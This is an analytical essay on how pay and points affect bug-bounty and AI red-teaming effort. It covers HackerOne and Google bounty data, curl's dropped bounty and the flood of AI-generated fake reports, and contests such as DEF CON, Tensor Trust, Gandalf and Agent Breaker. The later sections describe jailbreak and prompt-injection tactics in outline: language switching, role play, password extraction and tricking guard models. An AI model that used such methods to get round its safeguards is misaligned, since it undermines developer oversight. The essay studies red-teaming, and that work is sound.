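Looking for flaws in ordinary software is more like red teaming than forecasting is, because bug hunters, like red teamers, can work for weeks and find nothing. Some bounty programmes have changed what they pay while asking for the same kind of work, so we can compare their records from before and after the change.

The elasticity of supply measures how strongly people respond to pay. It is the percentage change in what they supply divided by the percentage change in what they are paid. If a company doubles its bounties and gets 20% more bugs, the elasticity is 20/100, or 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means supply grows by a larger percentage than pay. The calculation needs a starting payment above zero, because a rise from $0 to $500 can't be expressed as a percentage. Elasticities can therefore show the effect of raising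 payments, but not what would happen with points alone.

### A weak response across HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, made the first academic estimate of how the number of valid reports from bug hunters varied with the size of the bounties. They used HackerOne's own records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual programmes and over 50,000 valid reports in total. They adjusted for the programme's age, the company's industry, revenue and Twitter following, how quickly it resolved reports, and how many new programmes had just opened. In their strictest version, they compared each programme only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between companies couldn't affect the estimate.

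When bounties were 1% larger, programmes received 0.007 to 0.008 more valid reports a month, an increase of just under 0.2% for the median programme, which received four a month. Sridhar and Ng put the elasticity at between 0.1 and 0.2. On these figures, a company that doubled its bounties could expect about one extra valid report every two months.

Sridhar and Ng inferred that money wasn't the main motive, because if hackers worked mainly for cash, the companies that paid best would have received far more reports than they did. They suggested that hackers wanted experience and reputation, or wanted to do good.

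But a shortage of findable bugs would produce the same result, because hunters can't report flaws they can't find, even for twice the payment. Hunters report the easy flaws first, and the older programmes in the study (at the 75th percentile of age) received 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than the younger ones (at the 25th).

The data also didn't record how serious each bug was. Suppose hunters find one $5,000 flaw in March and ten $300 flaws in April. March has the higher average bounty but fewer reports, so higher pay seems to bring in fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng acknowledged that their estimate was probably too low for this reason. A similar problem arises if companies raise their bounties when they receive fewer reports. The researchers corrected for the possibility that a rush of reports slows a company's replies or attracts new programmes to HackerOne, but not for the possibility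 that the number of reports affects bounties.

They also found that a company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. This fits poorly with the idea that hackers want fame, since hackers looking for publicity would presumably prefer well-known targets. They may instead have been building a reputation on HackerOne, where a good record could help them regardless of which company's bugs they had found.

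Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than otherwise similar companies. Sridhar and Ng thought that some hackers might be selling the flaws they found instead of reporting them, since criminals can easily make money from a flaw in a bank's software. Financial companies may also have fewer flaws to find. The paper's abstract and results table are inconsistent about whether the gap is statistically significant.

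HackerOne's programme managers told the researchers that newcomers, who were eager for exposure, cared least about pay, and that the best hackers cared most. Earlier research cited by Sridhar and Ng found that the top 7% of hackers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. An estimate for the median programme could easily miss a strong response to pay from this small group.

### Google's July 2024 increase

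Google's main bounty programme had barely changed its rewards since 2013. In July 2024, it raised the maximum for flaws in its most important services from $31,337 to $101,010 but did not change rewards for flaws in the least important ones. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google, examined the results in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* using the company's internal data.

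They counted 957 bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024, covering 18 months before the change and six months from July 2024 onwards. They included only vulnerabilities that Google's reviewers had confirmed and counted each one once, so worthless reports couldn't have raised the total. They also left out bugs from grants and special events, which Google often aimed at top researchers.

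The researchers looked separately at three kinds of valuable bug. A bug's tier depends on where it is, and the top tier covers services with global impact. Severity describes the attack itself. Reviewers labeled reports "high merit" if they were of exceptional quality, and these often contained something new. The elasticities use the average amount Google paid per bug, which was far below the advertised maximum. The approximate figures in the first two rows follow from other results in the study.

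| Kind of bug | Bugs per month | Average payment | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 37 to 50 | Up about 170% | 0.206 | 0.088 to 0.451 |
| High or critical severity | About 10 to 16 | Up about 210% | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 1.50 to 5.66 | $5,064 to $11,567 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Top tier | 0.33 to 3.33 | $7,417 to $16,626 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

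The elasticity for all bugs is close to the HackerOne estimate, although Wang and colleagues used a different method. Google paid about 170% more per bug and got about 35% more bugs.

The top-tier figure is much larger, but it comes from very few bugs. Hunters found about six in the 18 months before the increase (0.33 a month) and about 20 in the six months after it (3.33 a month), a rise of 900%. The average payment rose by 124%, and 900 divided by 124 is about 7.2. If hunters had found nine top-tier bugs in the earlier period instead of six, the figure would have been about 4.6. Because there were so few bugs, the confidence interval is very wide. Even its lower end of 2.20 would be a strong response, so it is reasonable to conclude that top-tier bugs increased by a larger percentage than pay, but not to rely on the figure of seven.

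Google also redrew the categories in its reward table when it raised the rewards. If reviewers sorted the earlier bugs under the old categories, part of the jump could come from relabeling. Relabeling wouldn't explain the rise in high-merit reports, which reviewers judged on quality. But the interval for those reports extends below 1, so they may have increased by a smaller percentage than pay.

Higher pay increased reports of high- or critical-severity bugs hardly more than reports of bugs in general. This complicates the claim that higher pay brings in the most valuable findings, because severity is arguably the closest of the three measures to the harm an attacker could do. The extra money seems to have improved where people looked and how well they reported more than it increased the severity of their attacks.

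### What the comparison programmes add

More people might have hunted for bugs in late 2024 even if Google had not raised its rewards. To check, Wang and colleagues looked at two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of its services and one for its open-source software. Together, these programmes received 14.9 bugs a month before July 2024 and 16.5 afterwards, a rise of 11%. If the main programme would also have grown by 11% without the higher rewards, those rewards account for about 24 percentage points of its 35% rise.

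However, the average payment in these two programmes also rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the price list didn't change. Google's payments depend on which flaws people report and on reviewers' bonuses and penalties, so average pay in the main programme might have risen somewhat without the new rewards. If so, Wang and colleagues divided by too large a pay increase, and hunters responded more strongly to the new rewards than the elasticities suggest. Because pay also rose in the comparison programmes, they don't show what happens when it stays the same.

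The evidence for growth in total bugs is weaker than the evidence for growth in top-tier bugs. In October 2024, Google moved flaws in its cloud services, about 40% of the main programme's bugs, into a separate programme with similar rewards. The study combines the two programmes. When the researchers removed all cloud bugs from both periods, the total no longer rose, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. Publicity for the new cloud programme may have attracted hunters, and a large grant in December may have drawn top researchers away from the rest of the main programme.

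### Who found the extra bugs

Much of the overall increase came from people who submitted their first report after the rewards went up. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, and most never found a bug. Newcomers contributed more because a small group of them found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had.

After rewards rose, people who had reported to the programme before found fewer bugs in total, which is normal because some people always leave. But they found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, so the higher rewards seem to have shifted their attention to harder or more important targets.

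Wang and colleagues suggest that the productive newcomers may have been more experienced than earlier ones, worked harder because the pay was better, or come from other companies' programmes. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If Google drew good hunters away from rivals, an industry-wide rise in rewards would achieve much less than a rise by one company. AI developers who compete for the same few skilled attackers could face the same problem.

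### Why most hunters barely responded

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing hunters into two groups. Incidental hunters notice a flaw while using Google's products for something else. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but no reward can increase the number of flaws they happen to notice. Professional hunters look for flaws to earn income and choose their targets accordingly.

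The effort condition set out earlier gives the same result. Someone who has already noticed a flaw needs only an hour or two to report it and has a good chance of being paid, so a few hundred dollars was enough both before and after the increase. Finding a top-tier flaw may take many failed searches. For a hunter who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, the average top-tier payment covered about 74 hours of searching per bug before July 2024 and 166 hours afterwards. A target that takes about 100 hours per success therefore became worth that hunter's time.

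Top-tier bugs were also so rare at first, about 1% of the total, that a tenfold increase in them raised the total number of bugs by only 8%. An average over all bugs mostly reflects the low-paying ones. The same is probably true on HackerOne, where the median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, less than four hours' pay for that same hunter.

This suggests that red-teaming organisers would mostly waste money by paying more for easy breaks, but that paying more for a rare break in a strong model could bring in people who would otherwise work elsewhere. Every programme in both studies paid, so the evidence only compares smaller payments with larger ones. Some of the 487 people who reported bugs to Google may have been willing to do so for nothing.

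### Curl stops paying

The best-documented case of a programme removing its payments altogether is curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data across networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, and an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty later began covering the awards. Curl paid roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one.

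The bounty worked well for more than five years, as Stenberg describes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and earlier posts. By late 2024, the project had received 477 reports, of which 73 were real vulnerabilities and 92 were ordinary bugs. Five hunters earned 44 of the first 69 awards, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25. Some people who reported real vulnerabilities declined the money.

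Then the reports got worse. In its first six years, the project marked only 11 of 520 reports as "AI slop", according to Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*. By July 2025, about a fifth of that year's submissions were slop, and only about 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability. One typical fake cited a function that didn't exist and included an invented crash record.

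Each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each. At a 5% success rate, the team had to read 20 reports to find one vulnerability, or 30 to 240 person-hours of work. Bad reports were often quicker to dismiss than good ones were to check, but a long, plausible fake could take as much time as a genuine report.

Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to make things up. By then it had paid $101,020 for 87 reports, according to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*. Joshua Rogers, who had sent many good AI-assisted reports to open-source projects, told the magazine that the change would make little difference to findings that mattered. He said that anyone able to find a critical flaw in curl would do it for the fame, and that the maximum award of $10,000 was not much money to such a person. He added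 that a reward that would buy lunch in Sweden could be a large sum in a poorer country. The bounty could therefore attract many hopeful guesses without being large enough to attract experts.

Reports fell at first, then came back. The figures below come from Stenberg's posts and his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, including the February, early June and August 2026 issues. He has mostly given rates and weekly counts rather than a full monthly series.

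| Period | Cash offered | Where people reported | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | 477, about 7 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer than before | – |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| May to early June 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than 1 a day | 13 awaiting publication on 5 June |
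| July 2026 | No | Closed | None accepted | – |
| First week of August 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 1 |

The number of reports varied a lot from week to week. The project received ten reports in one week of early spring and seven in the next, of which one was a real vulnerability, according to the April issues of *Daniel's week*. On one Thursday in May, it received 18 within 24 hours. The 18 May issue compares this with two months' worth of reports two years earlier. In July, the exhausted team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg expected a backlog to arrive in August, but the number of reports stayed fairly low for the first two weeks.

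By October the team was overwhelmed again, but junk was no longer the main problem. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that fake reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI.

### Money, AI tools and a change of website

Stenberg stopped paying and moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so either change could have caused February's fall, and it's unclear whether removing the money drove away the junk reports and kept the experts. He later wondered whether people who sent slop just hadn't found the new address.

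The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, because GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as private comments. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the improvement in reports from that move, when their number rose to about double the 2025 rate. If most people had stayed away because there was no cash, a change of website shouldn't have brought them back. The use of GitHub probably explains some of February's fall in reports, though better AI tools could also have brought in new people to replace those who left over money.

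Better tools are the most likely reason for the rise in quality. Before the bounty ended, skilled users were already getting useful findings from AI, while other people were sending curl AI-generated nonsense. In October 2025, the curl team finished checking 809 possible problems flagged by two AI products, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real and the team fixed them, according to *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025. That percentage includes ordinary bugs, so it isn't comparable with the 15% of reports that were vulnerabilities.

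In an informal poll Stenberg ran in spring 2026, maintainers of more than 20 other open-source projects said they too were receiving more reports of decent quality. Busy maintainers were probably the most likely to answer. But the projects included Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, has long run a paid bounty, so the improvement was not limited to projects that had stopped paying.

Cash can't fully explain the earlier junk reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their reports had stayed level or fallen slightly, while curl's had risen sharply. Stenberg suspected money was a major cause of curl's trouble but couldn't explain why it had affected curl so much more than the others.

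Ending payments may have discouraged some people from sending whatever a chatbot gave them. Good reports kept arriving, but it is unknown how many more would have come with a bounty. Stenberg had accepted beforehand that he might lose some highly skilled professionals.

### Unpaid by curl, but paid by someone

Some of the people who searched curl for vulnerabilities after February 2026 did so for companies. *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 reports that an engineer at Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in June as part of a collaboration with OpenAI. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the date of that report. Aisle, which sells AI security tools, found six of the vulnerabilities published later that month, according to the 26 June issue.

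Anthropic also scans important open-source software for flaws. In November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). curl's team agreed that five were vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. An Anthropic employee using the same scanner had earlier found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would bring forward its October release to fix it.

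These searchers could not win a bounty from curl, but they had salaries or a product to promote. Their employers gain from announcing that they found a flaw in software that almost everyone uses. Reputation is clearly a reward here, though it goes partly to a company, which uses it to win sales and pays the searcher in cash. A little-known project, or an AI developer that makes its testers keep their findings secret, can offer much less publicity.

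By May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on security reports, and his post *The pressure* (2026) describes his wife's worries about his hours. Better reports take longer to check than bad ones. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he quotes Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them cost $128,000. An organiser in that position has little use for a reward that only increases the number of reports.

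### Google closes one programme and cuts prices in another

On 1 October 2026, Google also stopped accepting most new reports to its open-source bounty, one of the two programmes that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison. It cited "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw since 2022. Google still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain and plans to announce a new format in early 2027. It had warned in March about invented bugs and trivial ones, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

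Curl and the paid programmes may be getting similar reports and describing them differently, so the contrast between them may not mean that unpaid programmes get better work. Even in curl's good months, about 85% of reports didn't turn out to be vulnerabilities. Stenberg was still fairly satisfied because about 43% of all reports in 2026 identified an ordinary bug worth fixing instead. A programme that pays only for vulnerabilities could call the same set of reports mostly invalid.

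SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's awards, also stopped accepting new reports in spring 2026 because of the influx of AI-assisted research. Curl would therefore have lost that funding within months even if Stenberg had kept the bounty open.

Google has cut its Chrome rewards more selectively. Some are now a tenth of what they were, but a complete chain of exploits can still earn up to $250,000, according to SecurityWeek. The company expects its total payments in 2026 to exceed the previous year's record. This is roughly the approach that the 2024 results support, since it pays less for findings that are now plentiful and keeps a large reward for the rarest.

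Google is directing people to its other bounties and to a scheme that rewards patches while its open-source bounty is closed. Stenberg has complained that people who report vulnerabilities rarely contribute a fix. Proposed code changes are less trouble for his team because about 200 automated checks reject faulty ones before anyone has to read them. Paying for fixes that pass such checks could discourage guesswork without reducing the reward for good work.

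### Programmes that pay only in points

Between March and late October 2026, curl was in effect a points-only programme. It paid nothing, but HackerOne kept a reputation score for each person who reported. On 26 October, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), curl began sending reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to public pages on GitHub, where HackerOne's score doesn't apply. Such reports had made up more than 90% of submissions in recent years. About 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026, the same share as in the paid years up to 2024, but the number of real vulnerabilities reported is now far higher. The paid programme produced roughly one confirmed vulnerability a month, while the October 2026 release alone fixed 22, though salaried staff found some of those.

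The work has changed too much for this to be a fair test of points against cash. In 2024, curl's best hunters studied the network protocols and the source code, and some wrote their own testing tools. In 2026, a reporter could get an AI model to do much of the searching in far less time. The effort condition implies that a task that takes less time needs a smaller reward, so points may now be enough for work that once needed a bounty.

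Older evidence is sparse. Sridhar and Ng cite a study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that programmes offering more money tended to receive more reports. The study used public data from HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. This is only a correlation, as companies that pay more may also have more software to search. No study of ordinary software appears to have directly compared two similar programmes over the same period, one paying cash and the other awarding points.

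Curl's experience shows that deducting points deters only people who have already earned a score worth protecting. HackerOne lowers a reporter's score when a project rejects a report as not applicable, much as an organiser could deduct tokens for an invalid finding. Stenberg found that this worried experienced members a little and newcomers hardly at all, because a newcomer could open another account the following week. Bans failed for the same reason.

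A financial penalty would be harder for reporters to escape. People repeatedly suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report and refund it if the report was valid. Stenberg decided against this because handling payments and disputes from many countries would create more work, and because the fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

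## What unpaid and lightly rewarded red-teaming events produced

Bug bounty records mostly allow comparisons between smaller and larger payments. Several AI red-teaming events have offered only a game, a rank or a small prize, so they are a closer test of what points can achieve. None ran alongside a well-paid version of the same contest, so we can't tell how much a large cash prize would have added. Most also took place before 2025, when models were much easier to break, so their success rates are a poor guide to what the same people could do now.

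### What the organisers offered

DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted two of these events. In August 2023, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and two partners invited visitors to attack chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Contestants had 50 minutes each to attempt any of 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and seven judges scored their submissions, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. With 2,244 contestants, the prizes averaged about $6 per person, so probably few people came for them.

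The 2024 event, which McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues describe in *To Err is AI* (2024), paid cash for some reports. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, supplied an open model called OLMo and a document describing what the model could safely do. Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. A panel from Ai2 and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, paid for reports that gave it a reason to change the document. The payments totaled $7,400 from a $10,000 fund, or about $15 per participant.

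Other organisers built online games. In RedTeam Arena, which the research group LMSYS built with Pliny and his hacker community, players try to make a model produce a forbidden word and compete on a leaderboard. LMSYS said the game was not a bug bounty. In Tensor Trust, a 2023 game by researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, each player has a bank account of play money and writes instructions for a language model that guards it. Players steal from one another by getting each other's models to reply "access granted".

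In Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a password out of a model, and those who succeed move on to a better-defended level. Lakera later built Agent Breaker, in which players attack ten imaginary AI agents and a leaderboard ranks the players by total score.

Google and several universities ran Adversarial Nibbler, which asked volunteers for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. It had a leaderboard, and its second round added "milestone-based incentives". Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) don't specify these incentives in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, so participants in that round may have been paid. HackerOne and Hack The Box, a security training company, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges in September 2025. They promised the top players limited-edition merchandise "plus bragging rights", according to Bozdemir and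 Bertollo's *LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne*.

| Event | Main reward | People | Average work per person | Successes | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Three graphics cards | 2,244 | About 37 messages to a model | 2,702 of 6,384 submissions | Panel of judges |
| DEF CON 2024 | $7,400 in bounties | 495 | 0.4 reports | No total published | Panel from the developer and its partner |
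| Tensor Trust, 2023–24 | Play money and rank | 3,244 attackers | 128 attacks | 7.9% of attacks | Exact match with a set reply |
| Gandalf trial, 2024 | Reaching the next level | 15,448 | 18 prompts | 3% to 6% of players on the last level | The correct password |
| Agent Breaker, 2025 | Leaderboard | 947 | 205 different attacks | 10,935 attacks | Automatic score |
| Adversarial Nibbler, second round | Leaderboard and milestone incentives | 111 | 33 prompts | About 3,000 examples | Participants' own labels |
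| HackerOne and Hack The Box, 2025 | Merchandise | 217 active | 10 challenge launches | 1,772 solves | Capture of a hidden code |

LMSYS reported thousands of players for RedTeam Arena but no count of attempts or successes. The other totals count very different things. A success in Gandalf means finding a password that Lakera had hidden, while a bounty at DEF CON in 2024 required an argument that a panel of experts accepted.

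### How long people worked

Most of this work was brief. By the time Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) published *Gandalf the Red*, more than a million players had spent a combined total of a little over 25 years on Gandalf, an average of about 13 minutes each.

Sessions at DEF CON in 2023 were short because the organisers limited them to 50 minutes, not because people lacked interest. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day. Contestants sent an average of about 37 messages per session, fewer than the 89 tries that teams in Microsoft's later contest needed, on average, to beat a single classifier.

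Agent Breaker's players made more attempts. In *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues report 194,331 different attacks from 947 volunteers, an average of 205 each. But the game had ten agents with four levels each, so 205 attacks spread evenly would be only about five per level. Cash contests also get few attempts per target. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest averaged roughly 900 attempts each, but with 22 models and 44 target behaviours, that is less than one attempt for each pairing.

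These averages can hide a few people who worked very hard. Tensor Trust and Agent Breaker report the number of attempts but not the hours spent, and a player may spend an evening thinking before making one good attempt. Even so, the typical player in these events fell well short of serious effort.

### What it took to win a bounty

A researcher from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for best single submission at DEF CON in 2024 and described the work on the centre's blog. The researcher first looked for a jailbreak. Asking directly for dangerous information failed, but switching between languages got past the safeguards. The judges suggested improvements, and the researcher earned a first bounty after adding some statistics.

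On the second day, the organisers announced a harder tier, which required testers to collect hundreds of samples showing that the model had a substantial flaw. Confused by this, the researcher asked an organiser to explain and followed up a blog post and a paper on the subject. The researcher then looked for a risky use that the model's documentation had failed to rule out, and chose legal advice. When asked to summarise laws that didn't exist, OLMo made up their contents.

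A researcher wrote eight prompts that produced false legal information with high probability. The model's slow responses made it hard to develop more, so the researcher submitted a report. The judges replied that it was close to earning a large bounty but needed 20 prompts. The researcher wrote 12 more, for reasons that were "both monetary and interpersonal".

The money helped, and so did feedback from judges who read the work and explained what was missing. This feedback takes skilled people's time, so an organiser running a game for a million players can't offer it to everyone. It may matter more to testers than a place on a leaderboard, although no event tested this.

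Another entrant at the same event, a security engineer, responded to very small payments. He first submitted single prompts that had made the model misbehave, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them because one failure didn't prove a general weakness. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Contestants could then mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so the judges ended that payment for jailbreaks at the end of that day. This frustrated him too, but he kept going and finished with $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

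McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. This is the organisers' opinion about one man, but it suggests that small payments don't always discourage people, as they seemed to in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments. They may have worked here because he took them as a sign of progress towards something larger. The stricter rule also mattered, because without it he might have spent the second day collecting more $50 payments.

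### Where players got stuck

The 2025 contest by HackerOne and Hack The Box shows most clearly how success falls as tasks get harder. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active.

| Challenge | Players who solved it | Share of active players | Share of everyone registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 213 | 98% | 42% |
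| Hardest before the last | 133 | 61% | 26% |
| Last, with several steps | 74 | 34% | 15% |

The 98% is misleading because Bozdemir and colleagues counted people as active only if they had solved at least one challenge, which excludes anyone who tried the first one, failed and left. The fall from 61% to 34% is more informative, since by then the players had shown they could solve something.

Many of the best players failed the last challenge. By the end, 123 people had solved all ten of the other challenges. All of them tried the last one; 72 succeeded and 51 failed. Of the 93 players who solved fewer than ten challenges, 46 tried the last one and one succeeded.

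Those 51 people may have failed because they lacked the skill, ran out of time, or decided that merchandise and bragging rights weren't worth more effort. An organiser could test this by offering a random half of such players a substantial cash prize for finishing. If both halves did equally well, lack of skill would be the more likely explanation.

Gandalf's last level was harder still. In October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version of the game in which the last level combined three defences that players had already beaten one at a time. Of the players who had beaten everything else and tried this level, between 2.9% and 6.4% got through, depending on the version. The rest failed or gave up. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which developers would now consider weak.

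Falling success rates alone can't show that a bigger reward would help. They are consistent with the effort condition, since the levels get harder while the reward in a game usually stays the same, but they would also fall if everybody tried equally hard and few had the skill.

At DEF CON in 2023, contestants' success varied widely by task. ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76% of submissions claiming to have produced faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information. Getting the chatbots to break their own rules was much harder than getting them to make mistakes. Contestants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so these figures overstate how often an attack worked.

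### How much came from a few people

The three winners at DEF CON in 2023 had 58 accepted submissions, an average of 19 each, compared with 1.2 for the average contestant. They accounted for only 2% of the total because nobody could get far ahead in 50 minutes with 21 tasks. The 2025 contest also limited leads, since each player could solve a challenge only once. The third of active players who completed every challenge produced 45% of the solves.

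At DEF CON in 2024, contestants could submit as many reports as they liked, and one security engineer earned 32% of the money paid. That share depends on how the judges valued his reports, so he may not have made a third of the useful findings. Most of the 495 participants must have submitted nothing.

Bazinska and colleagues measured the quality of attacks by re-running each of the 10,935 successful ones from Agent Breaker against seven models. They kept the best seven for each of 30 combinations of agent and defence, and these 210 scored an average of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks they planned to publish, which exclude the best, averaged 0.18. The researchers chose in advance to keep 210, so the rest weren't necessarily useless. But the gap in scores suggests that most successful attacks were weak against other models and defences. The study doesn't report how many people wrote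 the 210.

The number of successful attacks in Tensor Trust also overstates how much players discovered. Soon after launch, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) noticed that leading players were reusing attacks on lower-ranked accounts with weak defences, so they restricted attacks on those accounts, for example by banning vowels. This made easy wins harder to repeat, but finding a way to attack without vowels may not have taught anyone much about real applications.

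Players also copied from one another. The game showed each player the full text of every attack on their account so they could repair their defences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, used the game's records to compare attacks a player had received with similar ones in circulation at the time that had never reached that player. When an attack broke a player's defences, the player used it against someone else within a week 10% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the attacks they had not received. About 23% of the attacks that made a model grant access directly used a text that the attacker had first received as a victim.

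Players also learned to defend themselves. After they changed a broken defence, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to attacks on other players. But because there was so much copying, an organiser who paid for each success would have paid for the same idea many times.

RedTeam Arena's rating system deals with part of this problem. It treats each round as a match between a player and a pairing of a model with a target word. If the player's rating is *a*, the model's is *m* and the word's is *r*, the player's estimated chance of winning is

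*P* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵐ⁺ʳ)

If *P* is the player's estimated chance of winning, a win raises their rating by *k*(1 − *P*) and a loss lowers it by *kP*, where *k* is a small fixed number. A win at a 10% chance therefore earns nine times as much as a win at a 90% chance. Attacking hard targets doesn't lower a player's rating on average, because a player with a 10% chance gains 0.9*k* one time in ten and loses 0.1*k* the other nine times.

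Ana, the hypothetical contestant who broke 24 pairings with a single wording, would gain less and less by repeating it on weak models. But the system measures only whether players win, so a player who copied someone else's method for beating the strongest model would rise as fast as the person who invented it.

### What developers did not already know

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event wrote all 21 tasks in advance, so contestants mostly confirmed weaknesses that people already suspected. One task did ask contestants to get a harmful reply without using any technique from the organisers' handout. It attracted 678 of the 17,469 conversations, compared with 2,350 for the task about a hidden credit card number. A task about models overcorrecting for minority groups attracted only 191, which fits Feffer and colleagues' concern about crowds working in a hurry.

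The organisers' later report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that the most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use. Role play, requests for stories and speaking with authority about a subject all worked well, and the last could make a model agree with something false. This finding is a useful warning that ordinary users may mislead a model by accident and then believe its answer. Using it to compare products would have been hard, because the dataset didn't label which company's model had produced each reply, and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training.

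The winning report of 2024 was only partly new to the developer, Ai2, which had already warned against using its models for legal advice, but in a document that contestants hadn't seen. Lawyers had also filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented, and AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* suggested looking for ideas in public records of such incidents. The guide acknowledged that OLMo's documentation left out much of what researchers already knew about safety. The bounty therefore paid people to point out gaps the organisers knew about, as well as to discover new ones. Ai2 did change its documentation, which helps anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

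Other reports from that event surprised Ai2 more, and some contained jailbreaks that its safety work had not accounted for. While checking them, the panel also found that the filter around OLMo was more permissive than expected. Instead of blocking the harmful requests it detected, the filter passed them back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse. McGregor and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 submissions revealed something new. They sent most of the submissions back at the first stage of review, usually because the tester had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

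Tensor Trust's players were better at combining and spreading ideas than at inventing them. Two of their popular tricks built on oddities in GPT-3.5 that others had already described publicly, although Toyer and colleagues believed the players were the first to use one of these oddities for prompt injection. Players also found a piece of text that often caused errors in OpenAI's service, possibly because of a fault in the software around the model.

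Toyer and colleagues adapted three promising attacks from the game and tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. One reliably got all three chatbots to tell a joke they would normally refuse to tell. The other two did no better than irrelevant text. The researchers had to do additional work to produce more serious jailbreaks, so the players had supplied useful material but not finished findings.

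The 2025 contest by HackerOne and Hack The Box was even less likely to surprise a developer, since the organisers built the systems and hid the secrets themselves. Even so, several players solved the last challenge without using the feature the organisers had intended them to exploit.

Adversarial Nibbler is the best example of volunteers finding things a developer would probably have missed. In its first round, in 2023, more than 70% of participants came from North America and Europe, and none came from Africa. For the second round, Google's team held events and online sessions for people in sub-Saharan Africa, and 83 of the 111 participants came from there. They contributed about 3,000 examples, some using slang or mixing English with local languages. Some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because cats are locally associated with witchcraft.

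The team changed the incentives and the recruitment at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the number of submissions. But no incentive would have enabled the first round's participants to write prompts in Igbo. The second round's volunteers could draw on what they already knew, as could the public-health professionals who forecast outbreaks for Hypermind.

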